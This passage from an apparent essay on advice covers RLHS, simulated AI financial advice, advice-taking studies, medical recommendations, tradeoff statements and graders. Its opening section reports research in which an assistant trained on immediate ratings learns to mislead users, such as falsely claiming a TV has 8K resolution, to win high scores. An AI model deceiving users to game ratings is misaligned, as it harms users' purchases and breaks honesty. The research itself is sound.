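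### Simulated hindsight

The results of advice may take years to appear, and developers can't ethically let people suffer from bad advice just to produce training data. They could simulate the results instead.

Developers commonly train assistants by *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, in which people rate answers and the model learns to produce highly rated ones. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this can reward misleading advice. A user who rates a conversation as soon as it ends has to predict how things will turn out, and the assistant influences that prediction. If the assistant falsely says that a television has 8K resolution, the user may buy it and give a high rating before finding out.

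In their method, *reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation*, the evaluator rates the advice only after seeing a simulated result. The user first acts on the advice, and then a *world model*, in this case another language model, simulates what happens. The world model can work without seeing the conversation, in which case false claims about the television affect the simulated result only by changing what the user does.

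A theorem covers how far ahead the simulation has to look. Suppose the user's reward at each step is between r_min and r_max, and each step counts γ times as much as the one before, where γ is less than 1. If the evaluator sees N further steps, the unseen future can change the difference in value between two courses of events by at most

γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min)/(1 − γ).

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, this limit is 9 if the evaluator sees no further steps and less than 0.05 if she sees 50. With a long enough simulation, her ratings become almost the same as they would be if she could see the whole future. But this assumes the simulated results are accurate.

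In the main experiments, language models played the users, the evaluators and the world model. The assistant helped a user who had a particular requirement choose among three products whose features only the assistant could see. The user's utility was −1 for a purchase that failed the requirement, 0 for no purchase, and up to 1 for a suitable purchase, depending on how its price compared with that of the cheapest suitable product. After training on immediate ratings, Llama-2-7B, a small open model, had an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but an average utility of −0.71. With hindsight training instead, its average rating fell to 0.41 and its average utility rose to 0.18.

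Liang and colleagues also had 200 people use assistants based on another small model, Llama-3-8B, in an imaginary shop.

| | Immediate ratings | Simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Users were equally happy with both assistants until they learned whether the product met their requirement. A tester who used only immediate ratings would have missed the difference.

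Hindsight training also made the assistant more truthful on unrelated questions. On one test for made-up answers, Llama-3-8B's accuracy rose from 41% to 52% after hindsight training on shopping alone, but fell to 38% after training on immediate ratings. So rewarding good consequences can also improve correctness, at least when false claims lead to bad purchases.

To test a weaker simulator, the researchers used Llama-2-7B as its own world model. It was less accurate than the much larger model in the main experiments, but utility still reached 0.12, compared with 0.18 with the larger model. This is encouraging, but the shop is an easy case because a product either has the feature or it doesn't.

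Training an assistant on outcomes simulated by a mistaken world model can remove its incentive to lie and still teach it to give bad advice. Suppose the model gives old boilers a 10% chance of breaking down when the true figure is 30%. In the simulation, going without the contract costs $150 on average, so the assistant learns to recommend that. Real owners who follow the recommendation pay an average of $450 instead of the $300 they would have paid with the contract.

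Outcome bias is a further risk. If the evaluator sees one simulated winter in which the boiler breaks down, she may mark down a sensible recommendation to skip the contract. In a simulation, unlike in real life, the tester can run the same winter thousands of times with and without the contract and show her the average costs. She would then be judging the quality of the decision, as far as the world model's probabilities are right.

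### A simulated lifetime

Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, use an economic model to simulate the consequences of following an AI's advice for a whole adult life. They asked about 1,000 American adults to write requests for advice on spending and investing. They then simulated 1,000 people from age 22 to 89. For each year of each life, the procedure was as follows:

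1. The researchers picked a request from a survey respondent of similar age, income and employment status, and replaced the figures in it with the simulated person's own.
2. GPT-5.2, OpenAI's latest model at the time, gave its advice, and a smaller model turned this into amounts to spend, save and invest.
3. The economic model drew that year's pay, job changes and investment returns, which determined the person's situation the next year.

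The baseline was what the survey respondents were actually doing. A third of them owned no shares, while over 99% of the simulated people owned shares at some point. More than a fifth of respondents in every age group had less than $10,000 in financial wealth, but almost everyone who followed the advice had a substantial buffer by 30. The advice was worse at handling shocks. When simulated people lost their jobs, they cut their spending by about half, even if they had plenty of savings. Under the best policy in the economic model, they would hardly have cut it.

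In Blumberg (2026), *What AI Tells People Seeking Low-Cost Financial Advice*, de Silva says AI is better than the ways many people make financial decisions, such as talking to friends and family. The simulation doesn't test this directly, because it compares the advice with people's current finances and assumes they would follow it every year. Real people might ignore the advice or give up after a bad year in the stock market.

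The simulation can detect differences that would be very hard to find in real outcomes. The researchers gave different groups the same random shocks, which removes much of the luck, just as it does to have two advisers inspect the same boilers. Requests written by people with low financial literacy led to about $46,000 less wealth at 60 than requests from people with high literacy. The low-literacy group didn't save any less, but the AI recommended fewer shares to them, which caused the gap. Someone who dislikes risk may be better off with fewer shares, though, so a score based on wealth alone could penalise good advice.

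The economic model used to judge advice can also be wrong, and a recommendation that is a mistake in one model may be reasonable in another. In the standard model, young people should hold mostly shares because their future wages are relatively safe. GPT-5.2 recommended fewer shares to people between 25 and 45. But if wages tend to fall when the stock market does, future wages are riskier and a more cautious portfolio makes sense. The researchers mention this as a possible explanation for the advice, although the model would also need to include the costs of entering the stock market.

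Similarly, the amount of saving is justified in the model only if people value spending next year slightly more than spending this year, which is an unusual preference. The researchers suggest that the AI might instead be protecting people from their tendency to save too little. If so, it is a mistake to score its advice against a model of people without that tendency.

A tester could run the advice through several models with different assumptions about wages, returns and self-control. If one assistant does better in all of them, an error in any one model matters less. If the ranking changes between models, the tester has to find out which assumptions fit the people who will use the advice.

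## How people use expert recommendations

The simulated savers in the last section followed their advice every year, but real people often move only part of the way towards an adviser's recommendation, or follow it for reasons that have little to do with how good it is. Psychologists have studied this with human advisers since the 1990s, mostly using one kind of experiment.

### The judge-advisor experiment

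The participant, called the judge, estimates a number such as the distance between two cities. She then sees an adviser's estimate and can revise her own. Some experimenters pay her for accuracy. They measure uptake by the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate)/(advice − first estimate).

Suppose a homeowner first thinks her boiler has a 10% chance of breaking down. An inspector tells her the chance is 30%, and she settles on 18%. The weight of his advice is (18 − 10)/(30 − 10) = 0.4. It would be 0 if she had ignored his estimate and 1 if she had adopted it.

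*Receiving other people's advice* (Yaniv, 2004) found that people gave their own opinions more weight than the adviser's. Psychologists call this *egocentric discounting*, and *Advice taking and decision-making* (Bonaccio and Dalal, 2006) reviewed the early research on it. In later results pooled from 129 samples, with 17,296 participants, people gave advice an average weight of 0.39. The true figure may be somewhat lower, because studies that found low weights seem to be missing from the published record.

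In the boiler case, a weight of 0.4 raises her estimate to only 18%, below her action threshold of 20%, so she goes without the service contract. If the inspector is right, this costs her $450 on average instead of $300, and she gets no benefit from his advice. If he had said 40%, the same weight would have raised her estimate to 22% and she would have bought the contract. The weight of advice therefore doesn't show whether the advice changed a decision, let alone whether it improved one.

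Researchers often treat a weight of 0.5 as the rational standard, because averaging two imperfect estimates cancels out some of their errors. If the judge and the adviser are equally accurate, unbiased and make independent errors, a judge who gives the advice a weight of w multiplies her expected squared error by

(1 − w)² + w².

This is 0.5 at the ideal weight and 0.52 at the average weight of 0.39. On these assumptions, someone who always used the average weight would get about 95% of the possible benefit, so typical discounting hardly matters.

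But people in these experiments often keep their own estimate on some questions and adopt the adviser's on others, instead of averaging the two. If they choose at random, their expected squared error is the same as without advice, even if the weight they give the advice averages 0.39. They gain only to the extent that they can tell whose estimate is closer. A tester who reports only the average weight can't distinguish these people from those who average every time.

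Discounting advice loses more accuracy when the adviser is an expert. Suppose the expert's errors are typically half the size of the judge's. The best weight for the judge to give the advice is then 0.8, which cuts her expected squared error to 20% of what it was. People do give more weight to advisers who seem good, but only about 0.48 on average, which would cut her error to 33%. Copying the expert would cut it to 25%.

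People gave advice an average weight of 0.37 when the adviser was described in neutral terms and 0.32 when the adviser seemed poor, a difference that could be due to chance. What the experimenters told people about the adviser predicted uptake most strongly. There was less evidence that people responded to the advice's actual accuracy, and only about a third of the results could be used to check this.

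Yaniv also found that more knowledgeable people discounted advice more, and that people gave advice less weight the further it was from their own opinion. Both can be sensible, since an expert has less to learn and a wildly different estimate may be a mistake. However, advice close to what someone already thinks rarely changes their decision, so people give the least weight to the advice that could help or harm them most.

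This would create a bad incentive for an adviser who was rewarded for how much weight his advice received. Suppose the homeowner's own estimate is 10%, and she would give a weight of 0.4 to an estimate of 30% but 0.6 to a closer estimate of 14%. If the inspector gives his honest estimate of 30%, hers rises to 18%. If he says 14% instead, hers rises only to 12.4%, which is further from what he believes, but he gets a higher score.

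The ratio also has technical problems. If the adviser and the judge give the same estimate, the denominator is zero and the ratio is undefined, even though the agreement may make the judge more confident. Some people move away from the advice, which gives a negative weight. Researchers commonly record negative weights as zero, which makes people look more receptive than they are.

### What kind of advice people want

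In the standard experiment the adviser supplies a number, but people who ask for advice usually expect more than that. Dalal and Bonaccio (2010), in *What types of advice do decision-makers prefer?*, compared four types of advice along with social support. In the boiler case, they might sound like this:

- A recommendation for an option: "Buy the contract."
- A recommendation against an option: "Don't go through the winter without cover."
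- Information about the options: "The contract costs $300 and covers the whole repair."
- Help with how to decide: "Multiply the repair bill by the chance of a breakdown, and compare the result with the fee."
- Social support: "It's hard to know what to do about an old boiler."

When there are only two options, recommending against one amounts to recommending the other. If the homeowner could also replace the boiler, a recommendation against one option would still leave her two to choose from.

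*How to give advice* (Jarrett, 2010) describes the two studies. In the first, hundreds of students read about made-up decisions, such as which job to apply for, and rated how satisfied they would be if a friend had given them various combinations of the five types of advice. They liked all five but consistently preferred information about the options.

In the second study, new students imagined they had asked an expert for advice on where to open a store, how to lay off staff or how to invest an inheritance. They again valued information most, but this time they also particularly welcomed a recommendation for a specific option, most of all in the investment case.

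Dalal and Bonaccio think people have these preferences because they want to make an accurate decision and to be free to make it themselves. Information can help with both. The neighbour who can mend his own boiler for $600 can combine the facts about the contract with his own costs and reach the opposite conclusion from the homeowner. The recommendation "Buy the contract" gives him no facts to use in this way.

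People seem to value deciding for themselves more than they expect others to. Nautilus' *Can I Give You Some Advice* reports on a study that gave test dilemmas to people in different cultures. Participants preferred to rely on their own thinking, but they expected others in their society to be just as likely to take a friend's advice as to decide alone. An adviser who makes the same assumption may overestimate how much clients want to be told what to do.

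The students rated advice they imagined receiving, and nobody checked whether the kind they preferred would have led them to better choices. Information about the options can also be useless, as the vague reply about old boilers in the first section was. Still, the researchers' suggestion that advisers should at least give information along with a recommendation is easy to follow. "Buy the contract, because a 30% chance of a $1,500 bill costs more than the $300 fee" names an option and also lets the neighbour see that the reason doesn't apply to him.

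### Does it pay to sound certain?

Many advisers sound surer than they should. Some are honestly overconfident, but Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice That Is Accompanied…*, cite evidence that some exaggerate on purpose because they think clients will reward them for it.

Research by Price and Stone in 2004 suggested that people use a *confidence heuristic*, presuming that someone who displays more confidence knows more. This is a reasonable rule if confidence usually comes from knowledge. For example, an inspector who has opened up the boiler will normally be surer about it than one who has only heard it described. The rule fails when an adviser can display confidence without the knowledge to justify it.

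In the boiler case, exaggerating the risk could hurt some clients and not others. Suppose an inspector believes there is a 30% chance of a breakdown but says the boiler is going to fail. The homeowner buys the contract, as she should have done anyway. The neighbour, who should buy only if the chance is above 50%, buys it too and is $120 worse off on average. If the inspector's pay depends on uptake, he gains from the neighbour's purchase and loses nothing by exaggerating to the homeowner.

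Competition can make this worse. Radzevick and Moore found in 2011 that people are more likely to choose advisers who give more precise estimates. Suppose two inspectors both think a repair will cost $1,000 to $2,000. One gives that range, but the other says $1,450 to $1,550 and gets the job. The honest inspector now has a reason to narrow his range too. If both do it, neither gains an advantage, and their clients no longer know how much money to set aside.

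Tenney and colleagues (2007, 2008) found evidence of a limit on these rewards. People tend to prefer an overconfident adviser to a well-calibrated one when they can't easily check each one's past accuracy. Once they know the record, a confident adviser who was wrong can lose more credibility than a cautious one. So an adviser who is rewarded when clients follow his advice has a reason to be honest about his confidence if they will see his mistakes.

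It can take a long record to expose him, though. If the inspector says 90% whenever he believes 30%, his clients will soon notice that many more boilers survive than he predicted. If he says 40% instead, someone would need to follow about 180 boilers to have an 80% chance of detecting the exaggeration, using the same 5% standard for false alarms as in the last section. A homeowner has only one boiler, so a moderately overconfident inspector is likely to be caught only if somebody collects results from many clients, and for advice like "take the job in the other city" there may be no results to collect.

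In 2018, Gaertig and Simmons questioned whether people want false certainty. Their paper *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* reports 11 studies with 4,806 participants, who received advice about an uncertain event and made a forecast. In most of the studies they then rated the advice, while in others they chose between two advisers.

The researchers varied two things that earlier work had tended to run together. One was how sure the adviser seemed of himself, and the other was whether the advice itself described the event as uncertain. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020) gives some of the wording:

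| | Example |
|---|---|
| Confident adviser, certain advice | "The Chicago Cubs will win this game." |
| Unsure adviser | The same prediction, after the words "I am not sure, but I think that" |
| Confident adviser, probability | "There is a 57 percent chance that the Chicago Cubs will win this game." |
| Confident adviser, uncertainty in words | "The Chicago Cubs are more likely to win this game." |
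| Confident adviser, range | "The Bucks and the Cavaliers will score between 197 and 217 points." |

Participants thought less of advisers who said they weren't sure. But they rated advice that gave probabilities or ranges, or called one outcome "more likely", at least as highly as certain advice, and when they had to choose between advisers, they more often chose the one who gave uncertain advice. The one exception was that they disliked an otherwise confident adviser adding "probably".

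These results fit the confidence heuristic better than they first appear to. An adviser can be completely confident that the chance is 57%, and giving such an exact number may suggest knowledge. People marked down advisers who expressed doubt about their own competence. It probably also matters that everyone knows a ball game is uncertain. A client might be less forgiving of an inspector who gave a range for the age of the pump, which he could look up.

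The 2023 paper measured whether people followed an adviser, since they can like one without following him. In 12 studies, 17,615 people made predictions, mostly about sports results, and then saw an adviser's best guess. About half of the participants in the sports studies also saw a range around that guess. For example, an adviser might predict that two football teams would score 45 points in total, with a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. In most studies, people then chose to submit either their own forecast or the adviser's, and they earned a bonus if it was accurate.

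In the sports studies, adding a range increased the share of choices in favour of the adviser by about 3 percentage points. The effect was small but went in the same direction in 11 of the 12 studies. Only two presented the adviser as a person, and the others used a statistical model, so the evidence on human advisers is thinner than the total number of participants suggests. Still, it gives no sign that admitting uncertainty by giving a range puts people off.

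Adding a range made advice more persuasive regardless of its quality. In one baseball study, the researchers made some forecasts less accurate by adding or subtracting a random number of hits, so that participants would have done better to trust their own judgment. A range increased the persuasiveness of good and bad forecasts by about the same amount. An adviser rewarded when people follow the advice would therefore attach a range to everything, including guesses.

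The adviser would also stop saying "I'm not sure", which could deprive clients of useful information. Suppose two advisers both tell the homeowner that her boiler has a 30% chance of breaking down. One has inspected it, and the other is repeating the general odds. If the second admits that he doesn't know her boiler, she learns that an inspection might be worth paying for. An inspection by adviser A would be worth $117 to her before his fee. If the second adviser leaves this admission out to seem more competent, the two forecasts look the same to her and she may not get the inspection.

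### When a doctor recommends the worse treatment

In the estimation experiments, people mostly stay closer to their own estimate than to the adviser's, but a doctor's recommendation can be much harder to resist.

Gurmankin, Baron and colleagues (2002), in *The Role of Physicians' Recommendations in Medical Treatment Decisions*, gave 102 volunteers an online questionnaire about imaginary medical decisions in which it was obvious which treatment would be best for the patient's health. The physician recommended that treatment in some scenarios, recommended against it in others, and made no recommendation in the rest, which served as the baseline.

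The recommendations significantly influenced participants' choices, and those against the better treatment led participants away from the option they would otherwise have preferred. This is uptake with negative decision value, because participants had enough information to choose well and the advice made their choices worse.

People may have a sensible reason to follow a recommendation that looks wrong to them. A patient whose doctor recommends what looks like the worse treatment might suppose that the doctor knows something she doesn't, and in real life that is often true. But the same assumption can mislead her when the doctor gives no reason, because she can't check whether the reason is a good one. If the doctor had to explain the recommendation, she could compare the explanation with what she already knew.

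In *The impact of a physician's recommendation and gender on informed decision making*, Meinhardt, Eggeling and colleagues (2020) asked 201 people, nearly all students, to imagine they had torn a knee ligament. Surgery and physiotherapy are about equally successful for most people with this injury, so the choice should depend on what the patient prefers.

1. Participants read about both treatments and marked their preference on a scale from 1 (surgery) to 7 (physiotherapy).
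2. They listened to a recorded consultation in which a physician described the two treatments and said that the decision should rest solely on the patient's own preference.
3. The physician then recommended one of the treatments, which the researchers had picked at random.
4. Participants marked their preference again.

The two groups began with similar preferences. Afterwards, those who had heard surgery recommended averaged 3.51, and those who had heard physiotherapy recommended averaged 5.64. Their attitudes also shifted, and each group thought better of the treatment recommended to it than the other group did. About 30% said the recommendation was the most important reason for their choice, and 38% named the information from the consultation. That information can't explain the gap between the groups, because it was the same for both.

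The physician in the recording knew nothing about the listener's fear of operations or willingness to do months of exercises. For a listener with no preference, the recommendation did no harm and may have spared her some indecision. For one with a mild but real preference, it could help only by accident. Telling people to follow their own preferences did not cancel the recommendation's effect. Meinhardt and colleagues suggest that doctors might wait to make a recommendation until they know what the patient wants, or make none.

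Participants became more certain of their decision and more satisfied with it when the recommendation matched their existing attitude. An adviser scored on client satisfaction could therefore do well by guessing what clients already favored and recommending it. The advice would also appear to have high uptake, unless the scorer compared clients' choices with what they favored before hearing it.

Something similar seems to happen with real patients. *Physician Recommendations Trump Patient Preferences in Prostate Cancer Treatment Decisions* (Scherr, Fagerlin and colleagues, 2017) followed 257 men whose cancer had not spread beyond the prostate. Such men can often choose between active treatment and surveillance, in which doctors monitor the cancer and treat it only if it progresses. Their urologists' recommendations predicted which they received, but their own initial preferences didn't. The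 recommendations depended heavily on the patient's age and how aggressive the tumour looked, and showed no relation to his preferences. Fewer than 15% of appointments included any discussion of the patient's interest in sex, which treatment can affect.

The study was observational, so it can't show how much the recommendations affected patients' choices. A man with an aggressive tumour might have chosen treatment once he understood the diagnosis, whatever his urologist recommended. The lack of any link between patients' preferences and the recommendations is harder to explain away. The urologists were using the medical information and leaving out how each patient valued the possible outcomes.

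Urology Times' *Study shows physician recommendations drive prostate cancer treatment decisions* describes a later study in which the choice of active treatment was again linked to the physician's recommendation but not to the type of preferences a patient had. The patients were very satisfied and felt little conflict about their decisions. However, a satisfaction survey can't distinguish whether their doctors had taken their preferences into account or the recommendations had changed what they thought of the treatment, as can happen according to the knee experiment.

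### Estimates and personal choices

Most of what psychologists know about advice-taking comes from studies of judgements that have a right answer. Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, in *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions*, reviewed 143 studies published between 2006 and 2020 and found two separate bodies of work: laboratory experiments by behavioural researchers and field observations by organisational researchers. In the laboratory, the adviser is usually an anonymous stranger on a computer screen. Of the 129 samples used to calculate the average weight of 0.39, the judge (the person receiving advice) interacted with the adviser by computer in 111 and face to face in only two. In the usual laboratory setup, the judge can't ask questions and the adviser can't find out what the judge cares about.

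The pooled results also cover only numerical estimates, whereas a choice between moving to another city and staying has no numerical midpoint. Someone facing that choice may follow the advice, ignore it, or use it to think of a third option, and the weight of advice can't describe that third response.

The case for moving halfway towards an adviser weakens as well. Averaging two people's estimates of the distance between two cities helps because both are estimating the same quantity and their errors partly cancel. If the homeowner dreads debt and her adviser doesn't, neither has made an error, and moving halfway to his attitude would only replace part of her utilities with his. She should perhaps give his 30% a good deal of weight and his feelings about debt none, but a recommendation of "buy" or "don't buy" combines the two, so she can't weight them separately.

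Limited evidence suggests that people may be most open to advice that nobody can check. When participants had no information about the adviser's quality, they gave advice an average weight of 0.35 on questions with a definite answer and 0.55 on subjective or uncertain ones. The second group includes both stock forecasts and ratings of services. An expert may well know more than a client about where a share price is heading, but has no such advantage in knowing how much she would mind living far from her family. Researchers have hardly begun to measure how much people defer to advisers on questions like that.

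## Stating tradeoffs, costs and the point where the recommendation changes

If an adviser explains what his recommendation depends on, the homeowner can separate his view of the boiler from his view of what a breakdown would mean to her. For example, he might say:

"I'd buy the contract. It costs $300, and in seven winters out of ten you'll get nothing for it, but in the other three it will cover a repair bill. It's worth the money if a repair would cost more than $1,000, assuming a surprise bill is no worse for you than a planned expense of the same size."

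What follows the recommendation is a *tradeoff statement*. A full one has four parts:

- The options, which here are buying the contract and going without.
- What the person gains and gives up with each.
- The *exchange rate* that the recommendation assumes, meaning how much of one thing she would give up for another. Here a dollar of repair bill counts the same as a dollar of fee.
- The *reversal point*, the value of a fact or preference at which the recommendation would change. Here it is a repair cost of $1,000, because 0.3 × $1,000 is $300.

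The repair cost at which the recommendation changes depends on how the homeowner weighs an unexpected bill against the fee. If she has no savings and each dollar of an unexpected bill is as bad for her as two dollars in fees, she should buy the contract whenever a repair would cost more than $500.

Every input to a recommendation can have its own reversal point. With a $1,500 repair bill, the homeowner should go without the contract if the chance of a breakdown is below 20%, which is her action threshold, or if the contract costs more than $450. The adviser should usually state the reversal point for whatever the client knows better than he does. Here that is the repair bill, because she knows who does her repairs, although he is the better judge of the boiler.

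### One sentence for people with different stakes

The table shows the expected cost for four people who each have a 30% chance of a breakdown and do what the adviser tells them.

| | Cost of an uncovered breakdown | Told "buy" | Told "don't buy" | Told "buy if a repair would cost you over $1,000" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homeowner | $1,500 | $300 | $450 | $300 |
| Homeowner with no savings | As bad as $3,000 | $300 | $900 | $300 |
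| Neighbour who does his own repairs | $600 | $300 | $180 | $180 |
| Tenant whose landlord pays for repairs | $0 | $300 | $0 | $0 |

The conditional recommendation is right for all four homeowners, as long as the one with no savings takes into account how hard the bill would be for her to pay. Each unconditional recommendation is wrong for two of them.

In the earlier example where one person in five was like the neighbour, asking about repairs before answering was worth $24 on average. Stating the point where the recommendation changes is worth the same $24, and nobody has to answer a question. But it only helps people who know roughly what a repair would cost them, so the adviser should add his own estimate, such as $1,500 for this model, and still say which option he would recommend at that cost.

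The vague reply about old boilers ended by telling the homeowner that the answer "depends on your circumstances". That was true, but she needed to know which circumstance mattered and at what point it would change the answer.

### Working out the exchange rate

Exchange rates are harder to state when options differ in more than money. The standard method comes from a 1976 book by Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa, *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*. In its simplest form, the value of an option x is

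V(x) = Σ_i w_i v_i(x_i),

where v_i(x_i) scores the option on attribute i, from 0 for the worst on offer to 1 for the best, and w_i is the weight of that attribute. The weights add up to 1.

Suppose the homeowner went without the contract, the boiler has failed, and three repairers can fix it.

| Repairer | Price | Days without heating | Score for price | Score for wait | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
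| Slow | $1,500 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.375 |
| Middle | $1,580 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.667 | 0.642 |
| Fast | $1,700 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.625 |

The totals use *swing weights*. She imagines facing both the worst price, $1,700, and the worst wait, four days. She would rather cut the wait to one day than the price to $1,500, so the change in wait gets 100 points. The price cut matters 60% as much to her, so it gets 60. Dividing each score by their total, 160, gives weights of 0.625 for the wait and 0.375 for the price.

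Asking about swings avoids the common mistake of saying that warmth matters more than money without specifying how much of each. Her points imply that three days of heating are worth $333 to her, or $111 a day. If the three prices had differed by only $20, price would have a weight of about 0.06 at the same $111 a day.

Adding up scores works only if the attributes don't interact. If one repairer also lent her some electric heaters, each day of waiting for him would matter less, and the sum would undervalue him.

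*Sensitivity analysis* means changing an input to see whether the best option changes. The middle repairer charges $80 more than the slow one and saves two days, or $40 per day saved. The fast one charges another $120 to save one more day. So the middle repairer is best if a day of heating is worth between $40 and $120 to her. An adviser can tell her that in one sentence, without mentioning weights. Her figure of $111 is close to the upper limit, so she might want to think longer before choosing.

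Changing one input at a time can be misleading, though. Suppose the homeowner learns that the chance of a breakdown is 25% and a repair would cost $1,100. The expected bill is now $275, so she should go without the contract, even though the chance is still above 20% and the cost is still above $1,000. When two inputs are in doubt, it is safer to give the rule itself, which is to buy if the chance of a breakdown times the repair bill is more than $300.

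There is some evidence that such methods help. *Clarifying Values*, a meta-analysis of randomised trials in medicine, covered 43 methods of helping patients work out what matters to them. Explicit methods reduced the share of choices that conflicted with patients' values by about 4 percentage points. Multicriteria decision analysis, which includes weighted sums like the one above, produced more choices that matched patients' values than the other methods did.

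### Whose values count

All this assumes that the exchange rate should be the client's own. Doctors and philosophers have argued about this for decades, and *Four Models of the Physician-Patient Relationship* (Emanuel and Emanuel, 1992) sets out the main positions. Its example is a 43-year-old woman with early breast cancer who has recently divorced and gone back to work. Removing the lump and treating the breast with radiation gives her the same chance of survival as removing the breast. It was unclear at the time how much chemotherapy would add.

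| Model | The patient's values | The physician's task | Advice to this patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paternalistic | Objective, and shared with the physician | Promote her well-being, whatever she currently prefers | Radiation and chemotherapy |
| Informative | Fixed and known to her | Give her the facts and carry out her choice | The facts about each treatment, with no recommendation |
| Interpretive | Unclear or conflicting | Help her work out what she wants and which treatment fits | Radiation without chemotherapy |
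| Deliberative | Open to revision through discussion | Also try to persuade her which health-related values are most worthwhile | Radiation, and joining a trial of chemotherapy |

The physicians who make a recommendation agree about radiation but not about chemotherapy, although they all know the same facts. The paternalistic physician tells the patient that "a few months of hardship now are worth the potential added years". That judgment weighs hardship against added years using the physician's values, and the patient can't tell how different hers would have to be to change the recommendation.

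The argument for informing patients without recommending a treatment is that a physician's expertise covers the facts but not the patient's values, which she knows best herself. Emanuel and Emanuel quote the physician David Eddy, who wrote of an imaginary patient, "What matters is what Mrs. Smith thinks." They also quote an American court that called refusing treatment a moral and philosophical decision for the patient alone. The knee experiment in the previous section is another argument for this approach, because a recommendation picked at random changed what people wanted.

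Emanuel and Emanuel object that the informative physician withholds help that a good doctor should give. Patients want someone who combines medical knowledge, experience of similar cases and an understanding of their lives into a recommendation, but the informative physician can't offer one for fear of taking over the decision. Their more fundamental objection is that the model is wrong about people, who are often unsure what they want. People can also reflect on their desires and change them, frequently by talking to someone who knows them well.

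Defenders of the informative model can reply that the alternatives are risky in practice. Emanuel and Emanuel concede that a rushed interpretive physician may impose his own values while claiming to describe the patient's, and that an overwhelmed patient may accept them. Critics of the deliberative model also object that doctors have no special knowledge of how much health matters compared with other things, and that a patient's treatment would depend on which doctor she happened to see.

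Emanuel and Emanuel still prefer the deliberative model. They answer that persuading someone is different from imposing on her, and that society already expects doctors to urge patients to stop smoking or practise safer sex. They add that patients choose doctors partly for the doctors' values and can switch if they disagree. This last argument is weaker for an AI assistant because millions of people may get their advice from the same few models, whereas patients can choose among thousands of doctors with different outlooks.

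They also accept that other models suit particular situations. The paternalistic model is right in an emergency, and the informative model may be right in a walk-in clinic, where the doctor sees the patient once and has no time to learn what the patient values. An AI assistant is in a similar position in many conversations.

A tradeoff statement gives the client a recommendation, not just a list of facts, and shows her the values behind it so that she can substitute her own. It works best when she knows her values or can easily work them out. Emanuel and Emanuel describe a 65-year-old woman who had decided against more chemotherapy if her leukaemia returned. It returned a few months before the birth of her first grandchild, and she was torn. If an adviser told her to have the treatment if living to see the child mattered more to her than avoiding the side effects, he would only be restating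 her problem. She needs a conversation about what she wants, as in the interpretive model.

### What patient decision aids achieve

The largest body of evidence on explaining tradeoffs comes from *patient decision aids*. These are pamphlets, videos or websites that describe a medical decision, give the benefits and harms of each option, and help patients work out which matter most to them. They resemble tradeoff statements without a recommendation.

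Stacey, Lewis and colleagues (2024), in *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions*, reviewed 209 randomised trials for Cochrane, an organisation that publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. The trials had 107,698 participants and covered 71 different decisions. Compared with usual care, the aids had these effects:

| Outcome | Effect | Trials measuring it | Certainty of the evidence |
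|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 11.9 points higher on a 100-point scale | 107 | High |
| Accurate idea of the risks | 1.94 times as likely | 25 | High |
| Informed choice that matches the patient's values | 1.75 times as likely | 21 | Moderate |
| Leaving the decision to the clinician | 0.72 times as likely | 21 | High |
| Regret about the decision | No difference | 22 | High |

*Impact of an informed choice invitation on uptake of screening for diabetes*, a trial protocol, describes an informed choice as one that draws on the best current evidence and reflects the person's own values. By this standard, two patients can make opposite choices and both count as successes.

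The aids changed what some patients chose. In the review's previous edition, Stacey, Légaré and colleagues (2017) found that people who used them were 12% less likely to choose a common blood test for prostate cancer and 65% more likely to start a new diabetes drug. They were also about 14% less likely to choose major elective surgery, though this result was of borderline statistical significance. The aids made no difference to choices about most other tests and screening.

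*Improving Breast Cancer Outcomes by Enhanced Activities in Early Detection and Diagnosis*, a review of earlier reviews, found that people given decision aids knew more about cancer screening, but it found no significant effect on how many went for it. A researcher who scored the aids by uptake would have trouble interpreting this result, because the aids might have done nothing useful, or they might have led some people to accept screening and others to decline it.

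The boiler example shows how the second explanation could work. Suppose the homeowner's sister planned to go without a contract and the neighbour planned to buy one. An adviser tells them both the $1,000 reversal point, and each makes the opposite choice instead. The sister is $150 better off on average and the neighbour $120, but the number of contracts sold is the same.

The evidence that decision aids lead to better choices is weaker than the evidence that they improve knowledge. Only about a tenth of the trials measured whether patients' choices matched their values. A choice also had to be informed to count as a match, so some of the improvement may be the gain in knowledge counted twice. The 2017 edition found no apparent difference in patients' health. This isn't surprising when the options are about equally good medically, but it means showing a benefit depends on how well researchers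 can measure what patients value. According to *An online decision aid for patients with prostate cancer*, 80% of the 209 trials came from English-speaking countries.

The trials also tested materials that specialists had prepared in advance for one known decision. An AI assistant would have to find the options, estimate the risks and guess the exchange rate within seconds, for any decision the user brought up. The results suggest that people can use accurate information of this kind, but they don't show that an assistant would produce it.

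### How a grader could check a tradeoff statement

Payments based on outcomes can't reward an adviser for this sort of detail, so a grader has to check it directly, some of it with arithmetic. If an assistant says that the chance of a breakdown is 30%, the contract costs $300 and the reversal point is a repair cost of $800, the grader can calculate that the reversal point should be $1,000. The grader can also repeat the request with a repair cost of $700 and then $900. If the assistant recommends buying the contract both times, it isn't using the reversal point it stated.

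Checking where the assumptions came from is harder. *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?* (Hallak, Ziser and Chechik, 2026) proposes a framework that divides an answer into parts. It separates the facts the user stated from the model's inferences and from assumptions that nothing in the request supports. It also separates firm requirements from preferences, and both from the list of products, the filtering of that list and the final choice. For example, a user who mentions harsh winters has given the model a reason to ask about driving in snow, but hasn't said that the car must have all-wheel drive.

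The framework lists 19 possible mistakes and the evidence a grader would need to establish each one. Five of these mistakes are especially relevant to statements about tradeoffs. Suppose the homeowner asks, "Should I get the $300 contract or just pay for an inspection? I'd rather not have a big bill this winter."

| Mistake | Example | What the grader needs |
|---|---|---|
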